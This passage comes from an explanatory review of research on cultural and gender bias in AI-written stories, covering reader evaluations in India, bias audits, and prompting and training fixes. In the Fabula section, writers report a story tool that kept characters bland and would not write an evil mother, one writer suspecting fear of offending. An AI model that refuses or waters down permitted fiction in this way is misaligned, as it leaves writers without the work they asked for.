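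Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more problem than stories set in cities of at least a million. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most, possibly because less has been written online about small places. The difference was modest. If we picked one story from each group at random, the chance that the small-town story had more problems would be 21 percentage points higher than the chance that it had fewer. Five of the six models did worse on small places. Aya, a model designed to be multilingual and multicultural, was the exception, but it had the most problems per story overall.

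This kind of evaluation is fairly cheap. Each reader received 1,000 rupees for two hours' work, so paying readers to judge 540 stories cost 108,000 rupees, or a little over $1,000. Training, translating instructions and the researchers' own time would add to that, but it is still far cheaper than a four-hour workshop about a handful of images.

### What the 88% does and doesn't mean

The 88% figure counts a story even if its only fault is a spelling mistake or a character who oversleeps before the alarm goes off, so it is not the share of stories that seriously misrepresented Indian culture. Readers were asked for "any and all comments" about things that seemed weird or out of place. One objected to a silver tray at a temple because people rarely take valuable silver into a crowd, and another objected to pupils looking at their phones because schools generally ban them.

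Bhagat and colleagues don't report how many stories would still have a problem if spelling and logic errors weren't counted. As a rough estimate, if the 0.8 cultural inaccuracies per English story were scattered at random, about 55% of those stories would contain at least one. The share would be lower if the inaccuracies were concentrated in the worst stories. Counting clichés, unlikely scenarios, oversimplifications and factual errors as well would raise it.

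The prompts may also have encouraged some of the problems. One was an instruction to highlight a culture through its clothing, food and music, which makes clichés likely. The study also had no stories by human authors for comparison. A novelist from Mumbai who wrote about a village in Odisha would make mistakes too, and we don't know how many these readers would have found.

The most important limitation is that only one person seems to have read each story. The researchers generated five stories for each of the 108 readers, which accounts for all 540. They therefore couldn't measure how often two people from the same town would mark the same passage.

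A single reader can also miss problems, so the true number could be higher as well as lower. Suppose each reader notices any given problem half the time. One reader would find 50% of them, two would find 75%, and three would find 88%. Three readers would also mark more harmless passages that happen to annoy one of them. A developer would probably learn more from 180 stories with three readers each than from 540 with one.

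### When readers disagree

In the earlier focus groups and surveys, one participant objected to a sentence about a wedding that included Kashi Yatra, in which the groom pretends to leave for a life of renunciation, because it wasn't a ritual in their culture. The participant may be right about their own family, but many Tamil Brahmin families do hold a Kashi Yatra, and a reader from one of them would probably not have objected.

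The best response to a disagreement depends on its cause. In this invented example, five people from one Tamil city read the same story.

| Passage | Readers who mark it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The temple priest is called Father Thomas | 5 | Correct it |
| The heroine shops at a market that doesn't exist | 1 | Look it up, and correct it if the reader is right |
| The groom performs Kashi Yatra | 2 | Find out which families do this, and make the couple's community clear |
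| The house smells of filter coffee | 3 | Keep the coffee if it matters to the plot, and otherwise choose something less expected |
| The widowed aunt says nothing at dinner | 1 | Ask the reader why, and take it seriously if she finds it demeaning |

A majority vote would leave the imaginary market and the silent aunt in the story. It could also remove the Kashi Yatra if the developer happened to recruit one more reader whose family doesn't perform it. Yao and colleagues kept each participant's judgements separate instead of reducing each community to one profile, and the same approach works for stories. A developer who keeps the comments with each reader's town, age and religion can check later whether an objection is personal or comes mainly from one group.

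### Models could answer questions about their own mistakes

The models may have made these mistakes because they didn't know enough about India. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues turned readers' comments into 1,683 questions that make sense without the story. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people checked them and rewrote the faulty ones.

For example, a wedding feast in one story included pakhala, a dish of fermented rice from Odisha. A reader commented that people don't typically serve it at weddings. The resulting question is which of three Odia dishes is typically not served at a wedding feast.

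On average, the six models answered 76.9% of the English questions correctly, and about 76% when each model answered only the questions based on its own stories. So in English, the models usually had the knowledge that would have prevented the mistake. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most misrepresentations come from models failing to apply what they know when writing. Similarly, in the CAPRI results, models could name a user's country but still gave prices in the wrong currency.

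This could happen because a question about wedding dishes directs the model to the relevant fact, whereas writing about a feast in Odisha only requires it to produce likely words. The name of a famous Odia dish is likely to appear whether or not anyone would serve it at that feast.

However, the quiz probably overstates what the models knew. About 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a model could get some of them right by guessing. The questions also cover only comments that someone could turn into a question with a clear answer, which is much easier to do for where a statue stands than for why an aunt's remark sounds wrong. Even for the questions that were written, pairs of checkers agreed only 68.5% of the time on whether there was a single correct answer.

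The average in the Indian languages was 59.8%, so missing knowledge or poor command of the language could explain a larger share of the mistakes there.

A quiz can't replace having people read the stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86.3% of the English questions correctly, the best of the six models, but its stories still had about four problems each.

### Counting errors rewards short and bland stories

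Of the six models, Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story, but readers found Gemini's stories considerably more relatable. A developer looking for the best model might therefore choose differently depending on which measure they used.

| Model | Problems per story | Problems per sentence | Cultural items per story | Cultural items per sentence | Share of items wrong, per story | Relatability (1–5) |
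|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 0.2 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 0.1 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 0.2 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 0.2 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama's stories contained about half as many cultural items as Gemini's, and the share that were wrong was nearly twice as high. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of four wrong items per story for both models, but about 83 correct items for Gemini and 42 for Llama.

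Llama probably made fewer mistakes in total because its stories were shorter. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that it may have avoided mistakes by writing generic stories, but Llama and Gemini both used 2.1 cultural items per sentence, and Gemini had fewer problems per sentence.

Gemma is a better example of blandness. Both it and Gemini had 0.1 problems per sentence, but Gemma used about half as many cultural items per sentence, and readers rated it 3.3 for relatability, compared with 4.1 for Gemini. Comparing the models by problems per sentence alone would miss these differences. The extreme case is the harvest story about an unnamed village, which contains no dish, name or ritual that a reader could call wrong.

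Error counts are still useful. Apart from Llama, the models rank in the same order by problems per story as by relatability. But a developer should also look at the share of cultural items that are wrong, which doesn't improve just because a story is short.

That measure also has a weakness, because every item that nobody marks raises the score. GPT-4.1 identified the items but wasn't asked to judge whether they belonged in the story. A model could therefore improve its score by adding jasmine, temple bells and silk saris throughout a story, unless readers objected to the clichés. This is a good reason to keep asking readers for an overall rating too.

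### What is known about alienation

These counts measure alienation only indirectly. The study's closest measure is the relatability rating, which averaged 3.25 out of 5. Stories with more problems tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.27, or −0.30 when the researchers counted problems per sentence. Either correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how readers ranked the stories.

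Most of what made a story relatable must therefore have been something else, perhaps the plot, the prose or the characters' feelings, none of which readers rated separately. A 50-year-old might also give a low rating to an accurate story about a teenager, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean the reader felt demeaned or left out.

For *Fabula*, 42 professional writers and academics gave interviews to Google DeepMind researchers or tried out a story-planning tool. Several writers noticed that characters they had left undescribed turned out white. One deliberately gave no hints about a character and kept getting "a 40 something white male".

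Another writer, a comedian and playwright with ties to Kazakhstan and Britain, asked for a Muslim character. The tool supplied a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else, a small example of what Bhatt and colleagues call templated localization. The writer also wanted a sassy older woman like the Central Asian women they knew, but the tool kept making her bland. The writer suspected this came from a fear of offending and complained, "come on, we can make her more sassy!" A different participant couldn't get the tool to write an evil mother.

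Blandness of this kind could alienate readers just as a stereotype can, since it suggests that women like these can't be funny, difficult or wicked. A check for offensive content would miss this problem and might even make it worse. But human authors worry about giving offence too. A South African screenwriter in the study hesitated to write a play in local slang, unsure whether it would work or come across as offensive.

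These complaints are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often. Many of the participants were based in Britain, the researchers recruited them through personal contacts, and some of the complaints came from only one person. The explanation about fear of offending is that writer's guess, which the study didn't test. The tool used Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time and has since moved to newer models. People trying to write something may also have different complaints from people who only read the result.

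### Losing a style without noticing

Readers may also fail to notice what they are losing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short English texts about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, as well as an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

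The suggestions made the two groups' texts more alike. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means the same in meaning. The suggestions also made texts within each country more alike, so part of the effect came from everyone getting suggestions from the same source.

To see which group's writing had moved towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with suggestions in one country with texts written without them in the other. Indians who used suggestions moved slightly closer to Americans' unaided writing, while Americans who used them moved a negligible amount towards Indians' unaided writing.

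The suggestions changed more than the choice of topic. Leave requests rarely mention festivals or food, yet a simple program could tell whether an Indian or an American had written an email 83% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, and only 60% of the time when they wrote with them. Grammar corrections didn't explain the effect, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

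Two texts about Diwali illustrate what was lost. An Indian who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used suggestions, also mentioned lamps but ended by describing a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided text about biryani explained the Malabar recipe, with nutmeg in the dish and date chutney on the side, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote the texts in each pair, and the researchers chose them as examples, so they don't show how common such changes were.

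The topics people wrote about changed less clearly. The model always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but the share of Indians who chose it barely changed, from 3 of 24 without suggestions to 5 of 36 with them. Sushi appeared in three of the texts Indians wrote with suggestions and in none of those they wrote without them.

The study measured the texts, not how the writers felt about them. The Indians might have seemed more satisfied than the Americans, judging by their behaviour. They accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, compared with 19% for the Americans, and finished 35% faster than Indians who wrote without help. They also had to edit the suggestions slightly more often. A company that tracked only acceptance rates would conclude that the feature worked especially well in India.

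### Trust and continued use

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether culturally wrong stories make people trust a model less or stop using it. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite research on users abandoning conversational systems, but that research isn't about stories. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that even direct comparisons of what people in different cultures want from AI are still scarce.

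The closest evidence comes from surveys. Yao and colleagues asked people in their four Asian countries about using language models for things like personal advice and ethical questions. More than 80% considered cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary", and most expected to be more willing to use a model better aligned with their culture's values. But people can easily agree with such statements in a survey, and the questions were about values, not fiction. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) found that people who saw a model as biased trusted it less for emotional support, but its evidence doesn't cover users in South Asia, East Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America.

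Stereotyped groups do not always trust AI less. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), non-white participants, and Black participants in particular, trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. That doesn't show that they were content with how models portray them. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), many of the Black users of AI writing tools described having to adjust to the tool's limitations. People may keep using a tool that doesn't suit them because it is useful in other ways.

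Trying to sound like the reader can also backfire. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang answered difficult questions about short videos, such as what colour a woman's watch was. Each person got suggestions from one assistant that used standard American English and another that used their group's way of speaking.

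The speakers of African American English trusted and relied on the standard-English assistant more and found it less frustrating. The speakers of queer slang had no significant preference overall, although the slang assistant gave them a stronger sense that someone was there. This was one short session about factual questions, and readers may enjoy dialect from a character in a story that they would dislike from an assistant. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a narrator who imitates a group's speech will make its members feel included.

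A developer could test continued use directly without much difficulty by offering a story app to families in several towns, having local readers correct the stories for half of the families, and comparing how many in each half still use the app after three months. The developer would also need to ask the families who stopped why they did, because some may have found the stories accurate but dull.

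## Finding stereotypes and omissions that no single story shows

Local readers can judge individual stories, but some faults appear only across many texts. For example, models' essays about successful countries rarely mention African ones. Similarly, a bedtime story with a boy as its hero is harmless on its own, but it is part of a pattern if hardly any of a thousand such stories have a girl as the hero.

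*Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an older example. In 95% of a model's stories there was one male protagonist and one female one, and every protagonist had a common Western name. A single story about Emily and James is fine, but the stories as a whole leave out names like Amina and rarely, if ever, pair two women. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) sorts the harms that build up across many stories into omission, stereotyping and subordination, in which a group mostly appears in positions with less power.

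### How to audit a set of stories

Finding such patterns takes counting. Most audits follow the same steps:

1. Write one prompt and keep it fixed.
2. Change a single detail, such as "daughter" to "son".
3. Generate many stories for each version, each in a new conversation, so that earlier stories can't influence later ones.
4. Record the same traits for every story, such as the hero's gender, job or surroundings. A program or a second model usually does this, and people check a sample.
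5. Compare how often each trait appears in the two versions, or compare its rate with an outside baseline.

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. They varied the child's gender, the storyteller (such as a grandmother or an uncle) and the family's country of origin, and kept 62,873 stories. They used psychologists' word lists to count words related to agency (initiative and achievement) and communion (warmth and connection to others).

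Agency words were 8.5% more common in the stories for sons, and communion words were 6.7% less common. In a 150-word story, that means less than half an extra agency word and about half a communion word fewer. A parent comparing two stories would not notice the difference, but its direction was the same for all 35 countries. The gap in agency words ranged from 0.4% for the Philippines to 16% for Iran.

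The researchers also checked the word counts against human judgement. Three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgements of warmth matched the counts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlations for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04) were too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample that small. So the result for warmth probably reflects something readers would notice in the stories, but the result for agency may reflect little more than word choice.

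Percentages can also exaggerate rare traits. Career words were more than twice as common in the stories for sons, but the whole collection contained only 320 such words.

### Ten stories without a girl

An auditor can compare how a model's stories portray daughters and sons without an outside standard, but needs one to judge whether the model writes about enough girls. The answer can then depend entirely on which standard the auditor picks.

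Suppose a parent asks for ten stories and none has a girl as its hero. If the model chose each hero independently and chose girls half the time, the chance of this would be 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The parent could be fairly sure that the model doesn't choose girls half the time, though half isn't the only reasonable expectation.

| Baseline | Share of stories with a female hero | Chance of none in ten stories |
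|---|---|---|
| As many girls as boys | 50% | 0.1% |
| Equal numbers of girls, boys and heroes of unstated gender | 33% | 1.7% |
| People who finished a short animal story | 13.4% | 24% |
| The workforce, for a job where 10% of workers are women (invented) | 10% | 35% |

The ten stories are strong evidence of bias under the first baseline, but they are not unusual under the last two. With more stories, the auditor could estimate the model's rate more precisely. If the true rate were 13.4%, a hundred stories would contain about 13 female heroes on average, and fewer than one in 10,000 such sets would contain two or fewer. But the auditor cannot determine which baseline is right by collecting more stories.

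Equal shares are easy to apply to boys and girls but work less well for ethnicity, because each group's fair share depends on how many groups the auditor lists. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) tested stories about 25 occupations against equal shares and found gaps of about 2% for gender but more than 10% for ethnicity.

Population shares suit realistic fiction, but the auditor still has to choose which population to use. Most of these studies use United States labour statistics, which are a poor guide to who drives a bus in Lahore. Stories that match the workforce also show children the world as it is, and many parents want stories to go beyond that.

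The third option, human-written stories, shows whether a model is more biased than the books it might replace. Those books are biased too, so a model that matched human authors would pass this test and still reproduce their biases. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), an earlier study of 300 popular children's books found that most of the common animals were usually male, and that frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. Wu, Wang and Mihalcea, in *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales*, also found gender biases across more than 1,900 older stories from 27 cultures.

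### Talking animals

The 13.4% in the table comes from the human comparison in *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a line in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. With seven animals and four destinations, they collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people had continued nearly the same line, always with the river as the destination.

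| | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all four destinations | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.9% | 46.7% |

Only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female. More than half of the female characters were cats. Mistral's model wrote 9 female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals, at 3.8%.

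Finkley and colleagues report that the models were one-sixth as likely as people to write a female animal. In the river stories alone, which give a fairer comparison, the models wrote about a fifth as many female animals as people did and about four-fifths as many males. The extra neutral animals therefore seem to have mostly replaced females.

The researchers argue from this that neutrality can erase people. Walsh suspects that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, but she and her colleagues could test the models only from outside. The format may also have contributed, since it's much easier to avoid pronouns in three sentences about a pig than in a whole bedtime story. The survey respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, who answered for a chance to win merchandise, so 13.4% is a rough guide to what human storytellers do.

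### Women at work

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for story openings about people in 106 occupations, 75 times each. Women usually made up 65% to more than 80% of the main characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only 5.

Compared with United States labour statistics, these models wrote too many women. But Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most female to most male, and for all ten models the order resembled people's stereotypes about the jobs more closely than the actual workforce. The models had raised the share of women in every job but left the jobs in much the same order, so a developer who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the old stereotypes had gone.

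Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, traced part of this to training. They tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at four stages, using stories about people in 15 occupations. Each stage after pretraining made female characters more likely, until the odds were 3.14 times those of the original model. If half the characters had been women at the start, 76% would be women at the end. The fine-tuning examples had only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the change.

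The six models in the animal study also included an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 of the same size. In that study, 3.2% of its characters were female and 85% were neutral. A model can therefore write too many female characters according to one audit and almost none according to another, and a single "gender bias" score would hide both results.

### Girls' hair and Egyptian deserts

*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) examines culture and gender together in 5,531 bedtime stories generated by GPT-4o and two open models, all three now old. The prompts were written as requests from a parent, and they varied the child's gender along with the parent's role, nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two people recorded the protagonists' traits in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o recorded them in the rest.

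Girls got 55.26% more traits to do with appearance than boys. Appearance made up only about 13% of all traits, so this could mean, very roughly, 10% of traits for boys and 15% for girls. "Hair" and "gentle" were among the words most associated with girls, and "adventurous" and "brave" with boys.

The stories for non-Western children put more weight on heritage, tradition and family. A similar emphasis appeared for some minorities in Western countries. "Heritage" was the trait most associated with African-American and Jewish protagonists, while white protagonists tended to be "friendly" and "helpful". A single story about a grandmother's traditions may be what a family wants, but it is a problem if Kenyan children are repeatedly given stories about their ancestors while American children are given stories about everyday lessons such as sharing.

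Whether a setting appears too often again depends on the baseline. About 61% of the stories for Egyptian families took place in a desert. For a story about a child's daily life, the better baseline is surely where people live, and nearly all Egyptians live in the Nile valley and delta. By that measure 61% is far too high, even though it is lower than the desert's share of Egypt's land. Mountains appeared in 99% of the stories for Tajik families, which is easier to defend, although children in Tajikistan also spend time indoors.

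### Hardship in poorer countries

A country's wealth also affects what happens in stories set there. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) asked five models for about 200,000 stories set in towns and cities in 190 countries. They measured how distinctive the vocabulary for each place was, counted the place names, and had GPT-4 label the emotions.

| Measure | Correlation with a country's income per person, across the five models |
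|---|---|
| Distinctive vocabulary | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Number of place names | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Share of stories with hardship | −0.38 to −0.54 |

Stories for richer countries were more distinctive, but only slightly, and for one model the link could be due to chance. A country's frequency in a large collection of training text predicted distinctiveness better than its income did. The results for place names and hardship are much firmer. Hardship appeared in 47% of the stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those set in North America.

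Some gap is to be expected, since poverty is more common in Niger than in Canada, and a model that never mentioned it would also be misleading. The study has no stories by authors from these countries to show how large the gap should be. About 99% of the stories also expressed some joy, so the typical African story here was probably about a family that gets through hardship. That plot is fine, but a child in Nairobi might also like stories about families with only minor problems, such as a lost kite.

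### Associations across 23 models and ten languages

All of these audits examined particular groups or traits chosen in advance. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range. The researchers gave each protagonist one attribute, such as a low income or a particular religion, and let the model fill in the rest. Combining 79 attributes, 36 situations, ten languages and 23 models produced about 650,000 stories of around 200 words each. Three language models then recorded 19 facts about every protagonist.

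The researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often. They used a measure called lift, which divides the percentage of a group that has an attribute by the percentage of all the model's protagonists that have it. If 10% of a model's female protagonists were office assistants, compared with 4% of all its protagonists, the lift would be 2.5. The researchers counted a pair if its lift was at least 2 and it passed a significance test that allowed for the huge number of comparisons.

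This produced 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated how harmful each one was, and 118 passed the threshold for harm, according to *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation* (Le Jeune and Rivera Campos, 2026), a study by the company Giskard. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) of these harmful associations. Larger and stronger models did no better. Twelve models linked Jewish protagonists with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary protagonists with the arts.

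Lift compares a model's output only with itself, so it can miss groups that are underrepresented overall. In the animal stories, cats were one-seventh of the characters but 53% of the females, a lift of 3.7. The test would flag the association between cats and females but not the shortage of females among the other animals.

The 23 models also rated the associations, and their ratings agreed moderately with the panel's (correlation 0.62). Every model produced associations that it rated as harmful. Le Jeune and Rivera Campos conclude that models can identify harmful associations but generate them anyway. But an association appears only across hundreds of stories, and each story came from a separate request. A model writing about one Jewish banker has no access to the other stories, so recognising the stereotype in a questionnaire wouldn't help it much in avoiding it.

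The models would also not be very good at auditing for harmful associations. They rated associations involving income, education, age and religion as less harmful than people did, and income and education were among the attributes that produced the most harmful associations.

The stereotypes changed with the language of the prompt. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. A link between living in the countryside and being illiterate, for example, appeared almost only in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about a language's majority groups and more about its minorities. Christians were an exception, with fewer in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese and more in the languages of mostly Christian countries. (The company's summary gives the opposite result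 for Christians in Arabic.)

An audit in English therefore can't show that a model is suitable for use in Hindi. Even the ten-language audit probably missed a good deal, because its raters were British, about 90% of them white, and may not recognise an insult that readers in Lucknow would. It also included no languages from Sub-Saharan Africa.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers about 350,000 children's stories from three small models. Swahili was one of its eight languages, but only about half of the stories requested in Swahili came back in Swahili. The results also suggest that a good score can be misleading. The smallest model showed almost no difference between stories for girls and boys, but the researchers attributed this to its stories being too generic to give any character much of a personality.

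### What the counts leave out

A count can't show whether a trait is demeaning. Suppose a girl cuts off her long black braid and uses it as a rope to rescue her brother. An audit would record a trait about appearance, just as it would if the narrator had spent the page admiring her looks. A count also can't show whether the offensive words that Bhatt and colleagues found among the cultural markers for 19 countries are demeaning in context. Rates can help auditors decide where to look, but people who know the culture then have to read some of the stories.

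Word counts also make it hard to tell who does what. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words across all the characters in a story, so "brave" in a daughter's story might describe her, her brother or a lion.

The effect on readers is even less certain. Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their results do not establish harm to children or show that models are more biased than human authors. Rooein and colleagues call for studies with real audiences, and Finkley and colleagues leave the question to future work. But *Laissez-Faire Harms* argues that such texts damage people's wellbeing, citing psychological research in which stereotypes did more harm the more often people encountered them.

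If that is right, the effect depends on how many such stories a child hears, which an audit of a model doesn't measure. A child who heard one of these animal stories every week for a year would meet about one female animal at the models' rate and seven at the rate of the people in the survey. Most children also hear stories from books, television and grandparents, and a parent reading aloud can change any "it" to "she". Researchers could test the effect by giving groups of children the same stories with different numbers of heroines, then asking each child to make up a story some weeks later.

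## Correcting a model that keeps one perspective

Suppose an audit shows that nearly all of a model's stories share one culture's idea of a good family or a happy ending. The developer can add a few words to the prompt, which costs almost nothing, retrain the model, which can be expensive, or choose among several options in between. Trying the cheaper options first makes sense, but each needs its own check because a correction can also make the stories worse.

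### Naming the culture in the prompt

The easiest correction is to tell the model which culture you want. Tao and colleagues tried this on their survey questions, telling OpenAI's models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. On their map of values, the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and each country's own fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, it fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

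Naming the country didn't help or made the match worse for 19–29% of countries and territories, depending on the model. When GPT-4o was told to be an average Finn, it became less like one, and its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. It may have exaggerated what it associates with Finland, though the test can't confirm that.

Those models date from 2020 to 2024. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five newer open models with a simpler instruction, "You are a citizen of [country]". The average distance fell for all five. For example, it fell from 2.22 to 0.97 for Llama 3.3 and from 3.15 to 1.78 for the larger GPT-OSS model.

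They also had a program search for better wording. A language model proposed instructions, and the program kept whichever brought the answers closest to the survey. On countries not used in the search, the best version of this method beat the simple instruction for four of the five models. It did worse for Llama 3.3 (1.35 against 0.97), so a developer should keep the simple instruction as a comparison.

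Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested more recent commercial models and found that how closely their answers match people's depends a good deal on how the prompt brings in the country. They used 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to people's real answers than a prompt in English that named no country. With that English prompt, the distances were between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

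| Model | Local language, no country named | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but even GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the gap. It could not have closed the whole gap, because the measure compares one answer with a whole population's answers, and some distance always remains on questions people disagree on.

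The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on questions such as trust in institutions. Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were further from the survey results than its default answers were. Like the Finnish result, this suggests that models handle large, well-known differences between countries better than small ones.

A developer could adapt the better wording for stories by first asking the model how people in a particular town would see the situation, then asking for the story. None of these three studies tried that. If naming a culture goes wrong, the stories will probably exaggerate cultural differences, so a developer should check the places where the default stories were already good. If characters in every Jordanian story now stop to pray, the model has probably learned one real difference and overused it.

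### Asking in several languages

Naming a country replaces one perspective with another. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent the same request in English, Chinese and Japanese to get several perspectives at once. Each version told the model that it was an assistant who spoke that language, and a fuller version added a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. The researchers then translated the answers into English and joined them.

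They asked for opinions on disputed social norms and for the names of people in various professions. They scored variety from 0 to 1 with the same kind of formula as *WorldView-Bench*. GPT-4o's score for the reasons behind its opinions rose from 0.08 with English prompts to 0.30 with the fuller version. Its score for the nationality, ethnicity and region of the people it named rose from 0.32 to 0.39, or to 0.42 with the basic version. An English prompt that simply asked for diversity achieved much of that second gain with less effort, scoring 0.37.

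Models also invented fewer people when prompted in the language itself. Human checkers searched for a sample of the Chinese people the models had named. With the basic version, 88% were real members of the profession when the prompt was in Chinese, compared with 73% when the prompt was in English and told the model that it spoke Chinese. The variety score can't detect this problem because it counts an invented Chinese singer as much as a real one.

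All four models are old now, and two of them did about 5% worse on mathematics problems with this method. It also suits lists better than fiction, because three stories can't be combined into one the way three lists of singers can. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, picking one of the answers at random instead. That would add variety across a thousand readers, but a parent in Chennai might get a story set in Osaka. For a single story, it is probably more useful to ask for plot ideas in several languages and choose among them. Any custom that appears in only one language's ideas is worth checking, because the model may have invented it.

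### Listing the customs before writing

Models often know a custom and still get it wrong in a story, as the quizzes in TALES showed. In CAPRI, telling a model to work out the user's background before answering helped with a similar problem. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A norm generator reads the situation and lists the social expectations that apply. A responder then reads the list and the original request and writes the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the list leads the responder to mention suitable clothing as well.

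To train the generator, the researchers collected 610 short statements of customs from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these into scenes in which somebody followed the custom, broke it, or was about to act. The generator learned to name the custom behind each scene. The responder needs no training, so the same generator can work with many models.

On 483 questions about cultural situations, a small Qwen model mentioned at least one expected custom in 52% of its answers without the generator's help and 77% with it. Thirteen other models also improved, and the smallest generally improved most. On a second set of questions, the same Qwen model hardly changed by this measure (81.3% to 81.6%), but the share of what it said about customs that matched the reference rose from 17% to 28%.

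Giving the responder access to the customs wasn't enough, because the hard part is deciding which ones matter in a given situation. When the researchers skipped the generator and gave the responder the three closest entries from the training data, its score fell slightly on the first set and to about 50% or below on the second.

The special training may not be necessary, though. Two people scored answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. An untrained generator given three examples did about as well as the trained one, with 75% of its answers mentioning an expected custom compared with 73%. A developer can therefore try the idea with a longer prompt and one extra request per story.

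Zhang and colleagues warn that such a list can present a country as uniform or turn a common practice into an obligation. A story based on it would then show a village where everybody obeys every rule. The scoring wouldn't catch this, because an answer earns credit for mentioning the custom. One sign of the problem is a character who explains to her own sister something both have known since childhood. The instructions should include a question about which customs people ignore or argue about, since plots come from these. They should also prohibit the generator from inferring anyone's identity from a name or a language. Otherwise, it will list the wrong customs for many people with a name like Maria.

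### Hidden instructions that add stereotypes

Some systems already add cultural details before they answer, and the results can be poor. Commercial image generators often pass a request through a language model that rewrites it, and users usually can't see this step or turn it off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined the rewriting in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and sent each one once without a country and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

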